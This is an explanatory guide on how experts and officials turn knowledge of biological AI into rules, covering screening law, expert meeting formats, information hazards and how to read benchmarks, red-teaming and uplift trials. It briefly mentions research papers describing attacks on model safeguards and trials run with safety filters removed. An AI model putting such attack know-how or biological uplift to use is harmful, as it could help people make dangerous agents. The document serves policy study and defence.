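# How experts and policymakers turn knowledge of biological AI into guidelines and safeguards

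## What biological AI does and who decides about it

Biological AI is artificial intelligence applied to living things and the molecules that make them up. Researchers use it to predict the shapes of proteins, write new DNA sequences and plan laboratory experiments, mostly in the search for medicines, vaccines and useful enzymes. Some of these abilities could also help a person make something dangerous, and governments, companies and scientific bodies have spent several years working out what rules should apply. The people who build the models and run the laboratories seldom write these rules. That work falls mostly to officials and legislators, few of whom have a background in machine learning or virology.

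### Two kinds of model

A biological AI tool, which some authors call a "biological design tool" or "biotool", is a model trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the protein folds and what it does. A model trained on millions of natural chains can propose new ones. One such model, ESM3, designed a green fluorescent protein, a harmless glowing molecule that biologists use as a visible tag. The new protein glowed even though, as Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, it shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein.

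A general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, is trained on broad data and handles many tasks, including some in biology. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a typical use. OpenAI connected GPT‑5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and had it look for a cheaper way to make proteins in a mixture of cell machinery, without living cells. GPT‑5 proposed a batch of mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT‑5 used the results to propose the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the fluorescent test protein cost 40% less to make than in the best earlier result. People still handled the reagents and improved the protocols, and the experiment covered only one protein in one system.

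The line between general-purpose models and biological AI tools is blurring. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, designed proteins to bind to a chosen target, and experiments confirmed that they worked. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology, to approved users in April 2026. Policy writers still tend to keep the categories apart. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) gives separate recommendations for general-purpose models and biological AI tools, with further sets for biological data and for DNA synthesis and laboratories. Anyone writing a rule for one category has to decide how it applies to a system that fits both.

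### From the screen to the bench

Biologists who engineer molecules or organisms work in a cycle. They design a sequence, build it as physical DNA or protein, test whether it behaves as intended, and learn from the result before designing again. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, reports that biological AI tools contribute most at the start of this cycle, in ideas and designs. The build step turns a digital file into physical material, often through an order to a DNA supplier. AI has since moved into later steps of the cycle, as the GPT‑5 experiment shows, but the experts Teran interviewed in spring 2026 said that automated laboratories could run particular workflows and could not yet handle the range of tasks a human researcher does.

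A design produced by AI is still a guess until somebody makes and tests it, and many designs fail. In gene therapy, for example, researchers use adeno-associated viruses, which cannot reproduce on their own, to carry genes into patients' cells. They have unusually good data on which versions of the virus enter which cells. Even so, the National Academies found that AI could only generate large libraries of candidates, which laboratories then narrowed down through repeated building and testing.

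A virus is much harder to design than a single protein, because a protein only has to fold and do its job, while a virus has to copy itself, infect a host and spread. In 2025 the committee judged that designing a self-replicating virus from scratch was beyond existing tools. Part of that judgement was out of date within the year, after researchers used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA, to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them proved viable in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, knew of no published case in which AI had designed a new human pathogen and experiments had confirmed it. The gap between designing a bacteriophage and designing a human pathogen still matters a great deal, but a rule based on what AI cannot do should state when that limit was assessed.

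### Two concerns and some vocabulary

Experts who worry about biological AI have two concerns. A model might let many more people do what trained biologists can already do, or it might let skilled people make things that nobody could make before. General-purpose models mostly raise the first concern and biological AI tools mostly raise the second, but agents that operate biological tools for a user raise both.

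The access concern depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with other available resources, such as a search engine. It also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, a chatbot that answers every question correctly may still leave a novice unable to do the laboratory work. Controlled studies have so far found more uplift on digital tasks than on physical ones, though some researchers think the tacit-knowledge barrier is overrated.

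Uplift also depends on who receives it. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting. A state programme would gain less relative to its existing capabilities, but a modest improvement could matter more there because the programme already has the staff and equipment to exploit it. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, from an expert forum convened by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), adds the concern that AI could raise the ceiling of harm by weakening defences, including outbreak surveillance and medical treatments.

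Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, researchers used protein models to predict which changes would help the virus escape immunity. Vaccine designers need such predictions, but so would someone trying to make a virus that evades vaccines. Because rules can seldom sort dual-use work by topic alone, many proposed rules depend on the user, the setting or the scale of possible harm.

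Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate or unauthorised acquisition, creation or release of harmful biological agents, while biosafety means preventing accidental exposure or release in legitimate work. AI policy has concentrated on biosecurity, and GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* calls for more attention to biosafety. It argues that accidents may become more common as AI draws more people into biology and leads to more ambitious experiments, particularly among hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories at the margins of standard safety systems.

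An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. For example, operators need a precise account of a weakness in a safeguard to repair it, but publishing that account could help others exploit the weakness. Experts advising officials therefore often cannot put their best evidence in a public report.

### Who knows what, and who controls what

Seven parties come up again and again in this field.

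| Party | What they know | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | What went into training; how the model did in tests | Training data, release, user accounts, refusals |
| Biologists | Which laboratory steps fail in practice; which results matter | Their own experiments and publications; often a biological AI tool of their own |
| Biosafety officers | How work in their institution's laboratories is really done | Day-to-day safety conditions, together with the institution's safety committee |
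| DNA suppliers | Who orders which sequences | Whether an order ships |
| Civil servants | Law, procedure, what an agency can enforce | The wording of guidance and regulations, within powers that legislators granted |
| Legislators | What can win a majority | Statutes and public budgets |
| Funders | What researchers plan to do, before they start | Grants and the conditions on them |

The first row covers a wider group than readers of AI news might expect. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Researchers examined 57 of the most advanced, and of those they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a copy can run or alter it, and the developer largely loses control over who uses it and what it refuses to do. The biosafety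 row also has a gap, since a hobbyist working at home has no biosafety officer.

### The ladder from guideline to statute

Advice on biological AI can take several legal forms, which can be ranked by how strictly they bind people.

A guideline is written advice on conduct. Any of the seven parties, or a scientific society, can issue one. In 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published guidance asking suppliers of synthetic DNA to check orders and customers. The guidance is voluntary (Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues, *Generative AI for Biosciences*, 2025). A supplier that ignores a guideline risks damage to its reputation and perhaps the loss of some customers. A guideline becomes binding only if a funder, employer, contract or law requires people to follow it.

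Technical standards turn general advice into requirements that an auditor can check. National and international standards bodies issue them, usually after long committee work by industry and government specialists. Most standards are voluntary, but a buyer can insist on certification, and a regulator can write a standard into a rule. A company that ignores a standard may therefore lose contracts even if it hasn't broken any law.

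With a funding condition, public money does the work. In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a framework for screening DNA orders, and the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, told its grantees to buy synthetic DNA in line with it. A funder can withhold or end a grant when a laboratory ignores the terms. It has no such hold over a privately financed laboratory. Funding conditions are also quick to write and quick to undo: an executive order in 2025 told federal agencies to revise or replace the framework. (An executive order is an instruction from the president to the agencies. It does not by itself create duties for private companies in the way a statute can.)

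Legislators pass statutes, which apply to everyone within their scope, regardless of who funds the work. Depending on the statute, breaking it can bring fines, the loss of a licence or prosecution. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill that would require DNA suppliers in the United States to screen orders and verify customers. Executives of several suppliers signed the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter also signed by biologists such as the Nobel laureate David Baker. One plausible reason for companies to support a legal requirement is that voluntary screening costs them money while their rivals can skip it.

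A higher level of authority is not always better, because a statute takes years to pass or amend and the legislators voting on it are the furthest from the laboratory. Teran reports, for example, that analysts think the Senate bill's method of comparing orders with known dangerous sequences may be insufficient now that AI tools can design unfamiliar ones. Legislators can avoid this problem by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the method to an agency or a technical standard.

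### What 130 interviews can support

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed people from most of these groups. Over ten weeks they held 130 video interviews: 43 with people from industry (including DNA suppliers, screening firms and AI companies), 41 with academics, 29 with government staff and 17 with people from think tanks and other policy organisations. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and was semi-structured, starting from a shared list of questions and then following the interviewee's expertise. In the abstract, published in October 2025, they report that about 76% "expressed concern over AI misuse in biology" and that 74% called for new governance frameworks.

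The raw counts are 99 and 96 out of 130, but their meaning is less clear than the abstract suggests. The study team scored each interview on four themes, with a 1 for "substantial mention" and a 0 otherwise. A substantive comment earned a 1 if it showed "support, engagement, or direct relevance to the topic". Read literally, that rule would give a 1 to someone who argued at length that fears of misuse are exaggerated. Interviewers also asked leading questions about which emerging risks people anticipated and which gaps they saw. The percentages do not estimate opinion among biologists or AI researchers at large, because the team chose interviewees for diversity of role and viewpoint, and those named as examples are mostly from American institutions.

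The paper wrongly reports that 91.8% of the interviewees who stressed misuse also found current DNA screening inadequate. That would be 91 people, but by the paper's own count only 61 of all 130 interviewees found screening inadequate. The correct share is 56 of 99, or about 57%. The 91.8% matches the reverse statement, since 56 of the 61 who found screening inadequate also stressed misuse. The error makes the experts look far more united about screening than they were, but it doesn't affect the 76% and 74% figures.

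Capital Factory, a Texas start-up hub, lists the co-author Emilin Mathew as a founder of Omnyra. Omnyra began as a Stanford student project on DNA screening, according to Stanford H4D's *Meet H4D Team Omnyra*. The paper recommends screening by function and names Omnyra's tool as an example. This commercial connection matters more for the screening answers than for the two headline numbers.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) repeats the 76% figure without its scoring rule, calling it the share of experts "expressing concern" in a passage about AI lowering the barriers to making weapons. The survey is decent evidence that well-placed people in all four sectors are discussing misuse, but it does not measure how likely misuse is.

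The 74% is weaker support for any particular rule than it looks. In the abstract, interviewees call for "new governance frameworks", but in the body of the paper they want "clearer governance standards", which a voluntary guideline could provide as well as a statute. Support was also lower among people from industry, the sector that includes the companies a screening law would bind. The paper counts 24 of these 43 people as calling for governance standards, compared with 16 of the 17 policy specialists.

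## Choosing the format and the participants

An expert meeting on biological AI can produce scientific papers, a list of policy options, a draft rule, or a better idea of how officials would behave in an emergency, but rarely more than one of these. Before choosing a format, the convenor has to decide what question the meeting must answer, who will act on the answer, and by when.

Convenors can easily overlook how a policy deadline limits what a discussion can cover. In May 2025, an executive order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise the US framework for DNA screening. Anyone who wanted experts to influence the revision had until early August to invite them, hold the discussion and get a text to the officials drafting it. "Which customers should a DNA supplier have to verify, and how?" would have been about the right scope for that schedule, while "How should we govern AI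 and biology?" would have been far too broad. The narrower question also makes it clear whom to invite: suppliers, the laboratories that buy from them, and the officials writing the framework.

A meeting can also help when no rule is pending and an agency doesn't yet know what to ask, as long as the convenor doesn't promise recommendations.

### What each format is good for

At a scientific conference workshop, researchers submit papers, reviewers select some, and the authors present them in public. This is a good way to find out what is technically possible, and it is cheap because many participants are coming to the conference anyway. NeurIPS's *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) is the website of one such workshop. However, the date depends on the conference calendar, and participants don't have to agree on anything.

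For a closed roundtable, the convenor invites a few dozen people from different sectors and publishes a summary afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) came out of a roundtable with more than 50 guests. Participants learn where experts disagree, and legislators' staff meet people they can call later. The format is poor for drafting, because fifty people sharing an eight-hour day have less than ten minutes each to speak.

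Drafting needs a smaller design workshop, where participants can debate a list of safeguards item by item. Two organisations, Helena and the US research organisation RAND, used a workshop to develop safeguards. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes another workshop, held in Paris with about 25 experts. With so few people, one missing perspective can change the result.

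In a crisis exercise, participants respond to a fictional emergency as it unfolds. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes one that NTI ran with the Munich Security Conference, in which participants discussed an invented pandemic in three stages: the outbreak, the discovery that extremists had used biological AI tools to cause it, and the aftermath a year later. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of a different scenario at RAND. Exercises are good for exposing missing plans and unclear authority, but they can't show how likely the emergency is, because the designers decided in advance that it would happen.

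| Meeting | Date | Size | Who came | Attribution | Funder | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTI and Munich Security Conference exercise | February 2025 | 14, plus two co-chairs | Senior figures from policy institutes, universities, industry and the military | Participants named, findings presented collectively | Open Philanthropy | Six findings and four recommendations |
| Federation of American Scientists roundtable | 12 June 2025 | Over 50 | Academia, industry, government, two congressional offices | Speakers unnamed | Future of Life Institute | Report with five policy options, January 2026 |
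| NeurIPS workshop | 6 December 2025 | Eight invited talks, 38 papers | Mostly university and company researchers | Speakers and authors named | None listed | Papers and recorded talks |
| RAND viral exercises | Report of 6 April 2026 | 119 people over ten runs | Senior officials, analysts, subject experts | Players unnamed | RAND's own income and donors | After-action report |

### The NeurIPS workshop

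NeurIPS is one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and its 2025 meeting in San Diego included a one-day workshop on biosecurity safeguards for generative AI. The organisers were mostly university researchers. They included Zaixi Zhang and Souradip Chakraborty, whose names come first on the study that drew on 130 interviews. On the workshop's website, the organisers promised to bring together experts in AI, synthetic biology, biosecurity policy and ethics. They hoped to build safeguards into the models, set benchmarks for predicting risk and start a global coalition for responsible innovation.

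Authors had until 29 August to submit papers and were due to hear back on 22 September. *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) lists the 38 accepted papers, six as oral presentations and 32 as posters. Judging by their titles, most are about building, testing or breaking safeguards. Only a handful are mainly about governance, including one on securing dual-use pathogen data and another calling for global governance of biological AI tools.

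The tentative timetable that NeurIPS posted had eight invited talks of 25 minutes, each with a few minutes for questions, and six oral papers with a strict limit of five minutes each. Speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, and Russ Altman of Stanford University. The programme listed no speaker with a government affiliation. It also mentioned a 45-minute panel, where a policy argument could most easily have developed, but had no slot for it.

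The papers are public, and *Videos from NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (Turner, 2026) links to recordings, including Altman's talk on mitigation and governance options. A civil servant who wants to know whether developers can make an open model safer by filtering its training data will find a paper on that question. But the material doesn't include a joint view on which safeguards are ready for a regulator to require, or a recommendation addressed to her agency. This is normal for a scientific conference, but the organisers had advertised "actionable solutions", and somebody would still have to turn 38 papers into a few pages that an agency could use.

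### The Washington roundtable

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation with roots among the atomic scientists of the 1940s, held its roundtable at a Washington hotel on 12 June 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, was its partner and funder. The guests included people from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan, and officials from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it.

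Participants received three papers beforehand. Hamza Chaudhry of FLI wrote about how to frame the risks, Oliver Stephenson of FAS about ways to reduce them, and Yong-Bee Lim of FAS about how experts picture future risk. Background papers save an hour of defining terms when half the participants know biology and the other half know AI. They also influence what participants think the problem is, and Chaudhry, who wrote the first one, works for the funder. To his credit, he included evidence against alarm, such as a RAND study in which chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the quality of attack plans. To guard further against bias, a convenor could commission one of the papers from a sceptic.

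In the discussion, some participants stressed wider access and others stressed new capabilities for experts, and several doubted that anyone could yet measure uplift with confidence. They agreed more on remedies, and broadly favoured several layers of defence over any single safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists reports these views with phrases such as "several attendees" and "others cautioned". Readers can't tell whether the doubters were virologists or AI company staff, which makes their doubts hard to weigh. Giving each speaker's sector would have helped without identifying anyone.

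One participant complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. FAS published its own report in January 2026, seven months after the meeting. It may have briefed the congressional offices privately before then. If it didn't, a two-page note within two weeks of the meeting would have been more useful to them than the full report in January.

### RAND's ten exercises

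The viral scenario belongs to a RAND series called Infinite Potential, in which groups face a sudden crisis caused by very advanced AI. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains how a session works.

Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In many sessions they play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on events 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, review the courses of action their fictional staffs propose, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and decide again.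 At the end the facilitator asks them to look back at their first decisions.

At a roundtable, an official can call a problem serious and ask for more research. The exercise makes that harder because the president needs a recommendation before the session ends. Note-takers record what the players disagree about and which capabilities and plans they wish they already had. Analysts then compare the notes from different groups. A concern that keeps coming up across groups is less likely to be one forceful player's preoccupation.

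In the viral scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues found that the players' recommendations depended on how they answered a few questions:

- Does AI merely add to what weapon-makers can already do, or does it change the threat entirely?
- Is it more fruitful to restrict AI models or to pursue particular dangerous actors?
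- Where do the thresholds for escalation and deterrence lie?
- How much scientific and commercial progress should the country give up for security?

An adviser would probably learn more from these questions than from a vote on policies, because the answers show where new evidence might change an official's mind.

The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, partly because the script begins after the virus has escaped, when it is too late to prevent the first release. The designers of NTI's exercise instead made the lack of guardrails on biological design tools a theme of the first discussion, and the report's first recommendation was to fund research on guardrails. Both priorities may be sensible, but neither exercise compared them.

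Another limit of RAND's format is that the designers write both turns in advance, so the second turn cannot show whether the players' first decision would have worked. ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short third-party summary, overlooks this kind of limit when it states that the exercises "revealed that containing advanced AI capabilities is likely infeasible". The exercises could show at most that the players came to believe this.

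It also matters who the players were. Smith and colleagues report that in the robot scenario, a separate set of four runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 were in a single run. The other participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had 11 analysts and only one current or former official. The same breakdown is worth checking for the 119 participants in the viral runs before citing them as evidence of what officials think.

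### Who should be in the room

Two officials from the agency that will write the rule are more useful than ten from other agencies, because they know which powers the agency has, what it has the resources to enforce and which earlier attempt failed. Judging by the titles on the participant list, only one of the 14 people in NTI's exercise held a government post. He was Colonel Roman Woelfel, who directed the German armed forces' microbiology institute. Several others were former senior officials, who could explain how governments decide but could not take the result back to a ministry and act on it.

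RAND's method for finding officials is worth copying. The team began with offices that already worked on AI policy, then added agencies whose duties AI might affect, even if they had little to do with it yet. Finally, it asked invitees and in-house experts for more names. Asking for referrals finds participants quickly but tends to bring in people who already talk to one another, so it should come last.

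It is hard to leave out companies that have a stake in the outcome. Two of NTI's 14 participants came from the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience: Emily LeProust, its chief executive, and James Diggans, who works on biosecurity. Suppliers know what a check costs, but they also stand to gain or lose from screening rules, and a large supplier may welcome a requirement that would put a small one out of business. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where participants made a similar point that security requirements a larger firm can absorb may threaten a start-up's survival. A convenor can manage this conflict of interest by inviting firms of different sizes, stating their interests in the report and leaving the final choice of recommendations to people who don't sell the product.

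Organizers can easily overlook biosafety officers. Nobody on NTI's list had that job, although biosafety officers would be among the first to notice if researchers started looking for ways around a new rule. Adding one or two of them, from institutions with different budgets, would take little effort for almost any of these meetings.

Including critics of the risk claims can change a meeting's conclusions. On Livermore's bioterrorism panel, participants argued that almost no terrorist organisations intend to use biological weapons, partly because such attacks are slow to attract notice and hard to claim credit for. The small apocalyptic groups that might want them usually lack the resources. Participants also expected AI to help with some of the work without replacing the many skills a weapon requires. Speakers on another panel stressed that AI could lower barriers and speed up the design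 of harmful agents. A convenor who had invited only the second group would have learned a lot about capability but little about intent. The people who write the rules should hear the sceptics' argument, although it is a weaker guide to the future because it rests on very few cases and a single exception could be catastrophic.

Guests from other countries matter most when a rule depends on foreign companies or laboratories. NTI's participants included Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, so Chinese perspectives were at least present. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (2025), a newsletter, describes a wider group at a workshop in Singapore on deliberate biological threats. Its 34 delegates came from 13 countries and had backgrounds that included public health, defence and law enforcement. The workshop was not about AI, but its guest list would be a good start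 for a meeting on biological AI.

### What may leave the room

Many closed policy meetings use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. The rule lets officials discuss ideas without committing their agency, and lets company scientists admit that a safeguard works badly. Organisers can adjust the rule, as NTI did when it published its guest list and FAS did when it named two congressional offices but no speakers. Invitees need to know before they accept whether their names will be published, since some employers will not let staff appear on a public list.

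The Chatham House Rule does not protect dangerous information, because it hides who spoke but lets participants repeat what was said. If someone explains in detail how to defeat a safeguard, 50 people may pass the explanation on. Information hazards need a separate rule, and the simplest is to leave out the dangerous details. A group deciding whether to fund better screening needs to know that a weakness exists, how serious it is and who has confirmed it, but seldom how to exploit it. Exercises make this easier because the script can state that someone has made a virus without explaining how.

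Some meetings need the detail, for instance when engineers must repair the weakness. The convenor can hold a separate, unrecorded session for the few people who will do the work, and agree beforehand who checks the notes. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable suggested a similar split for test results, with findings made public for accountability and sensitive details shared through protected channels. At Livermore, one participant cited the US State Department's reports on chemical weapons programmes as an example of informing the public without disclosing classified material.

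A conference workshop is the hardest format in which to restrict hazardous information, because authors come to publish. Several of the NeurIPS papers describe attacks on the safeguards of AI models. *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* mentions abstracts that open with a bold red warning about harmful content, but the warning doesn't stop anyone from reading them. Organisers should decide before the call for papers who will review submissions for hazards and what happens to a good paper that fails the review.

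### How meetings go wrong

When no decision maker attends, the participants usually address their recommendations to "policymakers" or "the international community", and nobody can say which office would receive them. In its first recommendation, NTI asks "national governments, industry, and philanthropic organizations" to support and fund a research agenda, which leaves each of them free to wait for the others. Earlier signs of the problem are a guest list full of former officials, or a discussion where nobody can say whether an agency already has the power it would need. When the right official can't come, a convenor can at least ask her beforehand what she has to decide and show her the draft before it is final.

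Participants who all share one view have trouble noticing it, because the meeting feels productive. Nobody questions the background paper, and the findings repeat what the invitation said. The NeurIPS workshop's organisers called AI biosecurity "dangerously underexplored" on their website before receiving any papers, and five of them wrote one of the six oral papers. They may well be right, but their workshop was unlikely to test the claim. Shared funding can also narrow the range of views. Open Philanthropy paid for NTI's exercise and is listed among the donors behind RAND's robot exercises. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but a funder can shape a field by choosing which meetings to fund. One remedy is to ask a known critic, before sending the invitations, who is missing from the list.

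Livermore's workshop illustrates the problem with asking too broad a question. *Biosecurity 2026* (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), the paper prepared for the workshop, set out five key questions, starting with "What are the main challenges to biosecurity?" Over two days, participants discussed foreign weapons programmes, wastewater testing, competition with China and a parasitic fly that attacks cattle. The most concrete next step among the summary's twelve takeaways is a trade association for biotechnology companies, with no named founder or date. Such breadth is defensible for a laboratory that takes stock of a whole field every two years, but an agency that had to write a rule by August would have needed to spend most of the two days on the subject of a single panel.

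## Presenting evidence that participants can weigh

In a debate about biological AI, one participant may cite a test on which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists, and another may cite a trial in which access to chatbots, including o3, did not help novices finish laboratory work. Both results are correct. An official who hears about only one of them will come away too frightened or too calm, so somebody has to explain what each kind of evidence measures before the participants discuss remedies.

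### From test scores to trials

The 94% figure comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on troubleshooting laboratory problems. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so researchers can track trends by putting the same questions to every new model. A high score is evidence that the model has the knowledge, but much weaker evidence that a novice would know what to ask, spot a wrong answer or manage to carry out a right one. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) summarises the biology chapter of the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by about 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio. The summary overstates the benchmark result when it describes o3's score as a leap to "tacit, hands-on knowledge", since the test was in writing.

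Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because a question that every leading model answers correctly no longer distinguishes between them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. A small rise in an average score can therefore hide a larger rise on those difficult tasks.

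Some newer benchmarks test judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records available at the time of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, then compared each agent's choice of next step with the laboratory's. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted past experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. The comparison is an imperfect measure because the laboratory's decision may not have been the best one.

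In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of a model. To test GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, two experts in pandemic science gave a version without safeguards short, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. One dangerous answer proves that a model can give one, but finding none is weaker evidence because it depends on who looked and how hard they tried. Two people using minimal prompts can't establish what a determined specialist would get.

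A controlled uplift trial compares people who have AI with people who don't, so it is the most direct measure of uplift. Teran considers such trials much more informative than typical benchmarks.

### The main uplift trials

RAND and OpenAI ran well-known trials in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares these with later trials, many of them tiny. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Two much larger trials appeared in February 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*), and Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices at a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The developer Reflection described a small trial of its own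 in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026).

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36, of mixed expertise | Attack plan on paper | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Written answers | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students; not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
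| Laboratory pilot, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory work | Trend in favour of AI; too small to tell |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% without AI; not significant |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices | Plan on paper | Not significant |

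Hong's team worked with Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They recruited people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and paid them to attend 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants got an equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no protocols or teaching in laboratory technique. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless gene-therapy virus as a stand-in. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

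Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. Because completion rates were so low, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

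AI made a much larger difference on the computer tasks. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could produce. Officials also need to know the baseline for the headline ratio, because a fourfold increase could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%, and they would react very differently to the two.

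### What a small trial can miss

Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Whether a trial can detect a real difference depends heavily on the trial's size.

Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 20% succeed with it. Most officials would want to know about a doubling. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

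7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

The 7.85 comes from the two conventional percentages, the terms in the first bracket measure how much chance affects each group's results, and the divisor is the square of the gap. A reliable trial therefore needs about 200 people per group, or 400 in all. With 77 per group, the chance of detecting the doubling falls to around 40%, and with 25 it is about one in six. With five per group, the researchers should expect an average of half a success in one group and one success in the other, which is too little data for any analysis to tell them much.

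"No significant effect" in a small trial therefore does not mean "no effect". The ten-person pilot whose results favoured AI also calls for caution, because its sample was so small.

Hong and colleagues planned for a much clearer difference than they found. They assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. But the tasks proved far harder than expected, and so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, as the team later calculated. Its main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter to AI raising it 2.6 times. A fair summary for an official is that a very large effect on novices is unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

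### Newer models and late evidence

The trial also didn't show why people failed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for one task, in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which is desk work, and then join them. The original count made the choosing step look more successful than it was. It showed that 56 of the 60 people in the chatbot group who asked for materials had requested the right pieces, but many had requested several pieces, with the right ones among them. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

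That raises the possible success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to 41%. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because those who found the right plan despite bad advice were probably more capable than the rest. Still, the reanalysis attributes part of the failure to wrong answers rather than poor lab skills. The researchers also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

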